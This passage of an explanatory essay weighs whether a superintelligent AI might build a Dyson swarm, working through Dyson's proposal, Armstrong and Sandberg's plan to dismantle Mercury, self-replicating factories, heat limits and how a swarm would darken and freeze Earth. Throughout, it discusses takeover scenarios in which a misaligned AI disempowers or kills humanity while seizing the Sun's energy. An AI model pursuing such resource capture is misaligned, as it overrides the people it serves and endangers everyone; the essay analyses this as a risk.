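# Superintelligent AI and humanity's expansion into space: the Dyson sphere scenario and the evidence for and against it

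## The question, the numbers and the terms

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including science and engineering. If anyone builds one, it could enable people to live on other planets and travel to other stars. It could also use the same factories, spacecraft and solar collectors for its own purposes, take the Sun's energy and the planets' matter, and leave people confined to Earth or dead. The usual example of industry on that scale is the Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure (more realistically, a cloud of separate collectors) that surrounds a star and captures most of its light.

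People who build AI have predicted expansion into space and warned of losing control of AI. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, predicted in June 2025 that people would "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", starting in 2030 (Fortune, 2025). He repeated the hope on Fortune's podcast in February 2026, but Fortune (2026) reported that he expected a scientific golden age in 10 to 15 years and travel to the stars at some unstated time after that. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of a superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes the warning and the demands for regulation that followed. Wang was talking about who runs society, but control also matters in space, because whoever controls the machines that industrialize it also decides what the Sun's energy is used for.

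No superintelligence existed in December 2026, but AI was already strong at mathematics. Common Dreams reported that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. In Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, Hassabis expected an AI with the full cognitive range of the human brain within two to three years, which is a less demanding standard than superintelligence.

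### Terms

"Superintelligence" has recently gained a second meaning because the Trump administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence." Common Dreams explained that Wang did not mean it that way. The Dyson sphere scenario concerns the older, narrower sense.

An aligned AI reliably pursues what the people it serves would want on reflection. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its makers or humanity would want. Under the first definition, an aligned AI could serve only a small group, and everyone else might then fare little better than under a misaligned one.

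A Dyson sphere is any structure that captures most of a star's energy output. The realistic form is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors, each on its own orbit.

Nobody could launch so many collectors from Earth one by one, so nearly every proposal relies on self-replicating machines, which build copies of themselves from local material. This industry grows exponentially, so how long a project takes depends largely on the doubling time. Forty doublings multiply the industry's size by about a trillion (10¹²). They take about 2,800 years at 1 percent annual growth, which doubles the industry every 70 years, but only 40 years if it doubles every year.

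*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, describes the interstellar version, a probe that lands in a new star system, copies itself there, and sends the copies on at a large fraction of the speed of light. These probes could not reach the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies away too fast for anything to catch them. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a probe launched now could still get to.

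### Dyson's proposal

The idea entered science as advice to astronomers. In 1959 Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested listening for radio signals from civilizations around nearby stars, which works only if those civilizations transmit. A year later the physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, proposed looking for heat, which a large civilization could hardly avoid giving off.

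Dyson argued that any civilization astronomers observe has almost certainly had industry for millions of years, because industry develops over thousands of years and stars over billions. He took it as a working hypothesis that such a civilization would have grown to the limits of its resources. He estimated those limits using the solar system as a model, where the usable matter is roughly the mass of Jupiter, 2 × 10²⁷ kg, and the usable energy is the Sun's entire output.

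Dyson then checked that exploitation on this scale was "not absurd". Growth of 1 percent a year multiplies industry by 10¹² in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart requires about 10³⁷ joules, which the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere with twice the radius of Earth's orbit, would make a layer two to three meters thick, which he thought was enough to live in and to hold the machinery.

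From outside, such a sphere would look dark but warm. Whatever its inhabitants do with the starlight, they must finally radiate the same power away as waste heat, or the sphere would keep getting hotter. A sphere of radius R that radiates the Sun's output L from its outer surface settles at the temperature

T = (L / 4πσR²)^(1/4),

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W per square meter per K⁴. At twice Earth's distance, R is 3 × 10¹¹ m and T comes out at about 277 K, a few degrees above freezing. An object that warm shines most strongly in the infrared, at a wavelength near 10 micrometers. Earth's atmosphere happens to be transparent there, so Dyson thought that telescopes on the ground could begin the search.

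In the 1960 paper, Dyson expected "Malthusian pressures", the strain of a growing population on its resources, to push any intelligent species toward using its whole star. He set aside questions of motive only in a 1966 essay, which the astronomer Jason Wright quotes at length in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023). Dyson's rule in that essay was that if a project is physically possible, however big or crazy, one technological society in a million might feel driven to do it.

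Neither version applies easily to AI. The first concerns a breeding species, but an AI might copy itself without limit or not at all. The second justifies a search among millions of stars, but one society in a million is a poor basis for predicting what a particular AI will do around a particular star. Dyson made no such prediction even about people: "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system". Anyone who forecasts a Dyson sphere built by AI therefore has to explain why the AI would want the energy. Wright mentions computing, a use that suits an AI well, and also points out that a sphere need not be planned. Collectors could accumulate until they block the star, much as a growing forest closes its canopy.

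Dyson meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, but science fiction turned the proposal into a solid ball. Wright (2020), in a review, recounts that Dyson answered letters about his paper the same year by calling a rigid shell or ring "mechanically impossible." Wright explains that a star's gravity exerts no net force on a uniform shell around it, so nothing keeps the shell centered. A small push would let it drift until it hit the star, and the shell would also buckle. Dyson credited the original idea to Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*, and in a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, he said he did not altogether approve of the name.

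### The quantities

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilizations into three types by their energy use. A Type I civilization uses an amount near Earth's level at the time (4 × 10¹² W). A Type II civilization harnesses the whole output of its star (4 × 10²⁶ W), and the example in the passage that Ćirković (2016) quotes is a Dyson sphere. A Type III civilization harnesses the energy of a galaxy. Later writers made the scale continuous, with Type 1 at 10¹⁶ W and a factor of 10¹⁰ between whole numbers. Humanity is now at about 0.73 on that version.

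Four figures matter more than the types.

| Quantity | Power | Share of the Sun's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | all of it |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
| Human energy supply, 2025 | about 1.9 × 10¹³ W | 1 part in 20 trillion |
| Bodily needs of eight billion people | about 8 × 10¹¹ W | 1 part in 475 trillion |

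The sunlight figure is the intensity at Earth's distance, 1,361 W per square meter, times the area of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun. The figure for human use is the world's total energy supply in 2025 divided by the number of seconds in a year. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts that supply at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). This is a high estimate of human use because it counts all the energy that goes into engines and power stations. Ember, a think tank that works on the review, estimates that two thirds of the supply ends up as wasted heat. Bodily needs are assumed to be 100 W per person, or about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day.

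The Sun gives off as much energy in one second as humanity, at its present rate, uses in more than 600,000 years. In 2023 Wright estimated that all the solar panels in Earth orbit had a total area of very roughly 0.1 square kilometers, enough to intercept only about 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's light.

The second and fourth rows are easy to confuse when people ask how little an AI would have to leave for humanity. The 800 billion watts in the fourth row would keep eight billion people alive if delivered as food. Keeping Earth as it is, with its crops, forests and weather, takes the full sunlight in the second row, about 200,000 times as much. Even that is a tiny fraction of the Sun's total output, and writers on AI risk disagree about whether so small a share is a reason to expect an AI to spare Earth or not to notice it.

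### Four outcomes

The evidence about AI and space bears on four possible outcomes:

1. People expand with AI's help. They or their descendants live beyond Earth and decide what happens to a large share of the resources there.
2. People live on but are disempowered. They survive, possibly in comfort, and no longer decide what happens to most resources.
3. People die, either because an AI kills them or because its industry makes Earth unlivable as a side effect.
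4. Little expansion happens. The engineering may prove too hard, or nobody, human or machine, may want that much energy.

Whether an AI is aligned does not by itself determine which of these outcomes occurs. A misaligned AI could bring about the second or the third, but an AI aligned with only a few hundred people could bring about the second for everyone else. Either kind of AI might have modest needs, which would lead to the fourth.

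The last outcome has had less attention than the others, and it covers more than failure. Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* describes a 2026 preprint by Sergey Ivliev, who argues that once AI can run a self-sustaining industry off the planet, building a resource-hungry empire no longer makes sense. In his view, the remaining reason to expand is insurance against disaster, using small "seed" probes to carry knowledge, and perhaps biological material, to other stars. A 10 kg probe at 1 percent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which is what humanity uses in about two and a half seconds. Propulsion would waste some additional energy, but a civilization could send thousands of such probes without anything like a Dyson sphere. The argument's weak point is its assumption that an AI would expand only to reduce risk, since an AI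 that valued computation for its own sake would have a use for any additional power.

### Two senses of "sign"

People call a Dyson sphere a sign of advanced AI in two senses: as a trace astronomers could find of a civilization or an AI elsewhere, and as a forecast of what an AI that needs a lot of energy would build around the Sun.

A Dyson sphere's infrared glow would depend little on why it was built. Wright calculated the best designs for several purposes, including computing, and found that the sphere's overall properties change by no more than a factor of a few from one purpose to another. Astronomers can therefore search without guessing what the builders want, but they could learn almost nothing about the builders from the heat. An AI that had killed its makers, an AI that had housed trillions of them in comfort, and a biological species with no AI could all produce much the same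 glow. Dust around a star also glows in the infrared, which is why Dyson, in the 1960 reply that Wright reports, held that excess infrared light would not by itself show that anyone had found intelligence.

No survey has yet confirmed a Dyson sphere. How much that counts against AI-built spheres depends on how many civilizations have developed AI, which nobody knows. It also depends on whether Ivliev is right about quiet expansion, because the probes he describes would be light and hard to detect.

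The forecast depends heavily on both motive and engineering. Epoch AI divides the usual argument into two steps. In the first, AI automates AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than human experts. In the second, enough of these AIs produce Dyson swarms and near-light-speed spacecraft within a few years. Epoch AI considers the first step quite plausible. On the second, it found that people rarely work out how hard any particular technology is to build, even though the timeline depends on it. The most striking exception it cites is a study by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who combined a 1980s probe design with a procedure for taking Mercury apart and argued that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonize the entire reachable universe.

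## Engineering calculations: how fast machines could surround the Sun

Armstrong and Sandberg reached their timetable of decades by exploratory engineering, which means calculating what could be done with machines that nobody can make yet but that known physics allows. The result is not a forecast of what anyone will build. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, for example, calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Epoch AI, which gives this example, admits that it picked successes and thinks the method might look much worse if the failures were visible too.

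In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) studied how easily a civilization could spread to other galaxies, using the Sun's output to power the launches. They assume that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, which includes making self-replicating machines, since bacteria copy themselves, and AI, since brains produce intelligence. They also assume that machines can take over any task people can perform. Their estimate of 31 years to build a Dyson swarm starts only once self-replicators and AI exist, which they expect at some point "over the next few millennia".

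### Taking Mercury apart

Dyson had imagined building from Jupiter, but pulling it apart would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Mercury is far smaller, and the energy needed to pull it apart, called its gravitational binding energy, is 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in 79 minutes. Mercury also receives about 9,000 watts of sunlight per square meter, between six and seven times as much as Earth.

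The builders start with almost none of the Sun's output and get the rest by feedback. Solar panels power mines and launchers, the launched material becomes collectors in orbit around the Sun, and the collectors beam power back to Mercury, where it lifts more material. Armstrong and Sandberg put numbers on this loop with five assumptions:

1. The first power source is one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
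2. A third of the energy that the collectors intercept arrives on Mercury as usable power.
3. A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing material, or is lost.
4. It takes five years to turn material into collectors and place them in orbit.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

The last assumption sets how heavy the collectors can be. A sphere the size of Mercury's orbit has an area of 4.21 × 10²² m², and half of Mercury's mass spread over it gives

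0.5 × 3.30 × 10²³ kg / 4.21 × 10²² m² = 3.92 kg/m².

That would make a sheet of iron half a millimeter thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call this ample because they expect the collectors to be mostly thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. Each mirror would be a film about a thousandth of a millimeter thick on a frame of struts.

The loop grows so fast because the first square kilometer of panels powers the launch of enough material for several hundred more before any of those switch on. It intercepts about 9 gigawatts, of which 3 gigawatts are usable and 0.3 gigawatts go into lifting material off Mercury. A kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape, so roughly 33 kg leave every second. Half of that material is usable, enough for about 4 m² of collector per second, or nearly 700 square kilometers over five years (ignoring Mercury's nights). In Armstrong and Sandberg's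 results, the available power rises in five-year steps at first, then gradually smooths into exponential growth.

They find that Mercury would be completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. They also argue that the details matter little once the loop is running. The arithmetic supports this, since starting with a hundredth of the panels would add only four or five years. They note that the first collectors may have to do without much iron, because most of it lies in the core, and that the builders would need some way to cool the core as they dug into it.

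### Six hours of launches

The finished swarm would power the launch of probes to the whole reachable universe. Each probe carries a replicator, the part that lands and copies itself. Fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate a payload with magnets, give the probe its speed, so it needs fuel only to stop. Stopping turns out to be very demanding. The relativistic rocket equation relates the change in speed Δv to the mass at launch m₀ and the mass that arrives m₁:

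Δv = c tanh[(v/c) ln(m₀/m₁)],

where c is the speed of light and v is the effective exhaust speed. A fusion rocket has v/c of about 0.084. To stop from 80 percent of the speed of light, it must start out about 450,000 times as heavy as what it delivers.

The payload therefore has to be tiny, and Armstrong and Sandberg chose 30 grams. They argued by analogy with acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram. An acorn is a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. As an upper limit they took 500 tons, the mass of a replicator that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 with very conservative technology.

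| How the probe stops | Speed | Mass with 30 g replicator | Galaxies | Launch time, 30 g | Launch time, 500 t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission rocket | 50% of light | 35 t | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% of light | 15 t | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% of light | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% of light | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

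The six hours in the paper's title is the time needed to launch probes with fusion rockets. Sending two to each galaxy takes 1.5 billion probes, with a total kinetic energy of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun radiates in one hour. The launches take six hours because the swarm delivers a third of the sunlight as power and the launchers waste half of that. Probes without rockets are slowed relative to distant galaxies only by the expansion of the universe, which works only for the farthest targets.

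With the heavy replicator, each of these times is about 17 million times as long. Armstrong and Sandberg still call 11,400 years insignificant, which is fair for journeys that last up to billions of years. That delay matters more for what an AI could do in the first decades after gaining control of the Sun's energy. Even then, the AI would not have to wait for the whole program to finish, because sending two 500-ton replicators to a single galaxy by fusion rocket would take about eight minutes of the swarm's power.

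Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies the most vulnerable part of the design. In their design, 40 of the fastest probes go to each galaxy because a grain of dust could destroy one. They write that reaching anything beyond the local group of galaxies would become problematic if there were ten times as much coarse dust.

### Factories that copy themselves

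The classic design for the self-replicating machines behind both the swarm and the probes came from a 1980 NASA-sponsored summer study. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the study's plan for a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and grow using only local materials. The factory could duplicate itself in a year, according to the summary in *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024).

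*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes a working group's example of how much self-copying could speed up production. A 100-ton plant that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. If the plant could copy itself and the number of plants doubled every year, after 13 years there would be enough plants to finish the job within one more year.

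The difficulty is closure, the NASA team's term for whether the system can supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs. The mathematician John von Neumann, who began the theory of self-reproducing machines, had pictured a robot in a "sea" of spare parts, picking out the ones it needed. This model shows that copying is logically possible but assumes that all the parts already exist.

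Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, says the NASA study assumed 90 to 96 percent closure, with the rest shipped from Earth. Marinko objects that the missing few percent are the hardest items to make, such as computer chips, precision bearings and sensors. Simpler materials and processes also pose problems. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which must themselves be made in a furnace. Nearly all electrical insulation on Earth is plastic and depends on a petrochemical industry. Separating ore usually takes gravity and water, and asteroids have very little gravity. Marinko knows of no study that works through even one metal-making loop step by step, starting from raw rock.

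Importing 4 percent might be acceptable for a Moon base, but it is unworkable for a swarm, because 4 percent of the collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's design would weigh about 7 × 10²¹ kg, more than the asteroid belt. A swarm needs closure so nearly complete that imports from Earth are negligible.

Designers have taken two approaches to self-replicating machinery. One is to simplify the machine until common rock can supply its materials. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a lunar system that recycles its chemical reagents, avoids exotic materials and runs on nuclear fission. The other is to rely on imports for a long time. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, proposes a human-supervised factory that gets its most complicated machinery from Earth until late in its growth. *Sustained Habitation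 Beyond Earth* (2026) also describes growth with imported modules as a useful intermediate stage. It describes local manufacture of a limited range of products as credible within a few decades, and an unattended industrial network as a harder problem.

When Shubov wrote, nobody had built a fully self-replicating factory, and he thought one might come only after people had settled the solar system. A superintelligence could build one sooner, because much of the remaining work is design. Shubov estimates that the system for shaping and assembling parts would by itself take perhaps hundreds of thousands of expert-years of theory and experiment. Many copies of an AI could get through the theory quickly, but tests of furnaces and chip plants would still take as long as the physical processes do. Marinko's missing plastics look easier to make than his missing chips, since most asteroids are rich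 in carbon.

### Doubling times

Without self-replication, building a Dyson sphere looks very slow. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) guessed that construction would take much longer than a thousand years, noting that cathedrals and the Great Wall of China took between a hundred and a thousand years.

Self-replicating machines would need about 55 doublings to grow from one square kilometer of panels to a complete swarm. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the machines finish removing Mercury in 31 years and place the last collectors five years later, an average of one doubling every seven or eight months. The five-year gap is a processing delay, separate from the doubling time. If each doubling took five years, the swarm would take about 275 years to complete.

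| Doubling time | Time for 55 doublings |
| --- | --- |
| 6 years | 330 years |
| 1 year | 55 years |
| 1 month | 4.6 years |
| 1 week | 1.1 years |
| 2 days | 110 days |

A doubling time of one month would thus shorten the project from decades to under five years. This calculation does not show whether industry could double that fast, and the quality of the evidence varies considerably between rows of the table.

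The first row is roughly where robots are now. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled over six years, according to *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought. Economic data support the second row. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used standard figures on American industry and found that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year with existing methods.

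Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* calculates how fast an energy supply could reproduce itself. A power system must produce enough energy to build another one before it can double. For an all-electric economy running on today's solar plants, this takes about a year and a half. Binder designed a system of flimsy panels meant to last one year instead of twenty-five, along with their cables, batteries and factories, and found that it could double in ten days to a month. However, robots and chips have longer supply chains than panels, and Binder thinks they could well be the tighter limit on growth. The design is also for Earth, which has an atmosphere and existing industry.

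Some factory machines already work at this pace. Shubov collected figures on how long industrial machines take to produce their own weight in parts, and found that a machine that makes steel pipe takes two days and machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days. He estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole chain from raw metal to finished part. The estimate excludes mining, smelting and electronics.

The fastest rows rest mainly on analogy. Forethought thinks physical labor could eventually double in days or weeks, with nanotechnology as the last stage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites duckweed, which can double its mass in under 48 hours, and a bacterium that doubles in less than ten minutes. These organisms show that matter can copy itself very fast, but unlike the machines in this scenario, they don't also have to make solar panels. Epoch AI calls such comparisons weak evidence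 on their own.

Wear also slows growth. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* describes a stock of industrial plant that produces new plant at a rate u, reinvests a share β of it, and loses a fraction δ to retirement. The growth rate is βu − δ, and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate. Plant that makes its own mass once a year, reinvests everything and loses a tenth to wear doubles in about nine months. Plant that diverts half of its output to other products and loses half of its stock to wear each year never doubles.

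### The heat problem

Exponential growth also assumes that Mercury can take whatever power the collectors send. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, asked what happens to the planet near the end, when much of the Sun's output is arriving there. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and the surface can lose heat only by radiating it. The Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gave the temperature of Dyson's sphere, also gives the temperature at which Mercury could radiate the Sun's full output L from its surface area A of 7.5 × 10¹³ m²:

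T = (L / σA)^(1/4) ≈ 97,000 K.

No launcher would survive on the surface of the Sun, which is at about 5,800 K. Iron and rock melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 K.

The same law can be run the other way, by fixing a temperature that the machinery can stand and asking how long the job then takes. Let E be Mercury's binding energy and f the heat released on the planet for every joule that goes into lifting. The time is

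t = f E / (σAT⁴).

At 2,000 K, Mercury's surface radiates 6.8 × 10¹⁹ watts. If each joule of lifting releases one joule of heat (f = 1), as thequantummilkman assumes, removal takes about 840 years. The similarity to Dyson's 800 years for Jupiter is a coincidence. In Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, only a tenth of the power goes into lifting. If the other nine tenths end up as heat on Mercury, f is 9 and the time rises to about 7,600 years.

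| Surface temperature | Time if f = 1 | Time if f = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 K | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 52 years | 470 years |

These times are somewhat optimistic because they are based on a constant surface area. If the planet has uniform density and shrinks as the machines remove material, it has less surface to radiate heat from, and every time in the table becomes two thirds longer.

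By thequantummilkman's estimate, Mercury would reach its maximum heat about two decades into the project. At 2,000 K, the planet can radiate only one part in 5.6 million of the Sun's output, so the swarm would still be about 20 doublings from completion when its growth stopped being exponential.

The physics of this objection is sound, and it rules out 31 years for the project as Armstrong and Sandberg specified it, unless very little of the power turns to heat on the planet. That depends partly on the design. In one passage they describe a mine that throws raw material into orbit for a factory there to refine, which would move most of the waste heat off Mercury. The launchers could also be more efficient. If only 1% of the lifting energy became heat, removal at 2,000 K would take about eight years. But the efficient launchers that Armstrong and Sandberg cite use superconductors, which would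 be hard to keep cold enough on a planet near the melting point of iron.

Storing the heat inside Mercury would help only briefly. Thequantummilkman calculates that at full power the planet would warm by more than one degree per second, even if the heat spread evenly, and would melt completely within hours.

### Ways around it

It is much easier to make the collectors lighter and lift less of Mercury. The 3.92 kg/m² in Armstrong and Sandberg's design is half the planet's mass divided by the swarm's area, which is more than a collector needs. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) gives the lower limit as about 0.8 grams per square meter, below which the pressure of sunlight would overcome the Sun's gravity and blow the collector away. A full swarm at that limit would weigh 2 × 10²⁰ kg at Earth's distance from the Sun, a ten-millionth of the Jupiter mass that Dyson had in mind.

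Sunlight and gravity both weaken with the square of distance, so the limit of 0.8 grams per square meter is the same at Mercury's orbit, where the smaller sphere would need only 3.4 × 10¹⁹ kg. Even if half the lifted material is useless, the machines would have to remove only one part in 5,000 of the planet. At 2,000 K, this would take three or four months with f = 1 and two and a half years with f = 9. An iron film a thousandth of a millimeter thick is ten times as heavy as the limit and would take about 3 years with f = 1 and 25 years with f = 9. Thinner collectors would therefore resolve most of the heat objection if anyone can make them, but collectors at the limit would have no mass to spare for heat engines, cells or transmitters.

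Collectors that are light enough would hover instead of orbiting, because the push of sunlight would balance the Sun's gravity. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) uses a simplified model to study whether such reflectors would stay in place. A single reflector shaped like a uniform disc always drifts out of position, but one with a supporting ring can in principle stay there. A swarm of hovering reflectors is also unstable unless it is arranged as a dense cloud, which can stabilize itself without steering. The study covers the forces on the reflectors, but not whether anyone could assemble such a cloud.

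Using asteroids instead of Mercury would also ease the heat limit. For bodies of the same density, the energy needed to take one apart grows with the fifth power of its radius, while the surface that radiates heat grows only with the square, so the heat-limited time grows with the cube. A body a tenth as wide as Mercury, about the size of the large asteroid Vesta, would take ten months, compared with 840 years for Mercury. Machines could also work on thousands of asteroids at once. But the belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, and half of it would provide only 28 grams per square meter for a full swarm at Mercury's distance, which is plenty for thin film but far too little for the original design. Sunlight in the belt is also about fifty times weaker than at Mercury, so the industry would start more slowly or depend on power from closer to the Sun.

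The builders could also stop early. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, calculated that perfectly efficient collectors at Earth's distance would need an area of only 13,500 square kilometers, about the size of Montenegro, to match humanity's energy use in 2019. Reaching that area from one square kilometer would take 14 doublings instead of 55, and the work would not risk overheating Mercury.

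The heat limit would be fairly loose even for an AI that wanted much more energy than this. With Armstrong and Sandberg's heavy collectors, a surface at 2,000 K and f = 1, the machines could still add enough capacity each year to capture about another 0.07 percent of the Sun's output, which is 14 billion times humanity's present energy supply. The objection is a problem for plans to capture nearly all the sunlight within a few decades using heavy collectors, but an AI could have enormous amounts of energy long before it finished such a plan.

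### Cost, reliability and willingness

None of these calculations includes a price for a swarm, and even the cost of the self-replicating seed is uncertain. At $1,400 per kilogram, Shubov's 2020 figure for the cheapest launches to low Earth orbit, launching NASA's 100-ton seed would cost $140 million, plus the cost of landing it on the Moon. Developing the seed would cost far more, and nobody can estimate that cost well without knowing how to close the gaps that Marinko lists. Armstrong and Sandberg say only that even a small, conventional mining operation on Mercury would cost a lot and that a government would be unlikely to attempt it. Epoch AI wants researchers to state how many AI workers a project has and how fast they run, and then estimate how long the technology would take to develop. No such estimate yet exists for the Dyson swarm, so the decades in these calculations cover construction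 but not the time needed to develop the technology.

Reliability is just as uncertain. The loop on Mercury has to run through dozens of doublings without serious interruption, while the machines repair one another and conditions keep changing. Marinko notes that experience with machines in deep space goes back only about 50 years, to the Voyager probes, which have survived through redundancy and by switching off instruments. The intergalactic probes would have to restart after journeys of up to billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that a payload that can lie inert for an interstellar trip can also do so for a longer one, but no experiment has tested this for anything close to the time required.

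For their calculations, they also assumed that humanity has a "collective burning desire" to colonize the universe. They doubted that real societies would focus so completely on one goal, and expected launches to use whatever energy people had left over from their own amusements. An AI in sole control of the machines would not need to persuade anyone, though it might not want the energy.

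## Physical calculations: what a Dyson swarm would do to the Earth

An AI that wanted the Sun's energy would probably collect it inside Earth's orbit, because sunlight is stronger there and Mercury supplies the material. The collectors would then be between Earth and the Sun.

Earth uses very little of the Sun's light. Seen from the Sun, it is a disc of radius R = 6,371 km at a distance d of about 150 million km. By that distance the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of radius d, so Earth's share is

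πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion. This is plain geometry and holds whatever anyone builds. Letting that share through is harder than the fraction suggests.

### A closed swarm inside Earth's orbit

If collectors covered the whole sphere at Mercury's distance, no sunlight would reach Earth. The swarm would radiate the energy it absorbed as waste heat, except for any it sent out of the system in another form, such as the radio waves that Wright mentions. Its outer surface would be at about 630 K and would shine most strongly at a wavelength near 4.6 micrometers. Plants use light between about 0.4 and 0.7 micrometers, so photosynthesis would stop, and Earth would lose nearly all of its food supply.

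The temperature is less obvious. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple energy balance for a planet with an atmosphere, and it extends easily to this case. Earth's surface, at an average of 288 K, now gives off about 390 watts per square meter. If g is the fraction of normal sunlight that still arrives, and F is the infrared from the swarm in watts per square meter, averaged over the whole surface, then

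σT⁴ = 390g + F.

Earth absorbs only about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter, but the atmosphere lets that light in and then traps the heat, so sunlight warms the surface more than the same amount of infrared from space would.

| Closed swarm at Mercury's distance | F (W/m²) | Average surface temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the energy leaves as heat, in every direction | 340 | 278 K (5 °C) |
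| A third of the energy leaves the solar system in beams or fast probes | 227 | 252 K (−22 °C) |
| The swarm sends its heat away from Earth | 0 | about 34 K (−239 °C) |

In the last row, only heat from radioactive decay inside Earth warms the surface, and the air would eventually freeze. Even if the oceans kept losing heat at today's rate, they would take more than a century to freeze through.

So any closed swarm inside Earth's orbit would leave the Earth dark, but how cold the Earth became would depend on where the builders sent the energy. If the swarm doubled every seven or eight months, the average in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, it would go from blocking 1 percent of the sunlight to blocking all of it in about four years.

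### Why a gap is harder than it looks

The obvious way to keep sunlight reaching Earth is to leave a gap in the swarm. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that this would mean giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, which is the share that falls on Earth. His argument is about whether an AI would be willing to give up even that much. As an engineering estimate, the figure is too low for a single layer of collectors, because it treats the Sun as a point.

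The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so the sunlight that reaches Earth fills a column that narrows toward the planet. Any collector inside that column dims Earth's daylight. At Mercury's distance the column has a radius of about 430,000 km. A hole that wide in the swarm would take up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, some 30,000 times the fraction of the Sun's light that Earth receives. Most of the light passing through the hole would miss Earth, and a second layer of collectors farther out could catch it. Builders would therefore have to give up at least the light that Earth receives, and they could approach that minimum only with extra equipment.

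The hole also has to move through the swarm to stay lined up with Earth. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about AI risk, notes that collectors nearer the Sun must orbit faster than Earth. At Mercury's distance, they would circle the Sun every 88 days. A hole fixed in their formation would circle with them and line up with Earth only once every 116 days.

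If the Sun were a point, a ring kept clear so that Earth always looks through it would take up R/d of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The Sun's actual size makes the ring much wider. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki, 2025) gives a formula for the zone in which a distant observer would see an orbiting object cross a star's face. The zone's width in radians is twice the star's radius divided by the object's distance from the star. Adjusted for an observer as close as Earth, the formula gives a clear ring of about 0.7 percent of the sphere, more than 170 times the point-Sun figure.

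A worse problem is that no set of ordinary orbits can cover the rest of the sphere and leave the ring empty. The plane of every orbit passes through the center of the Sun, so a collector on a tilted orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per circuit. Only collectors that hover on the pressure of sunlight, like the reflectors McInnes studied, could stay out of the ring.

### Timing, tilting and lamps

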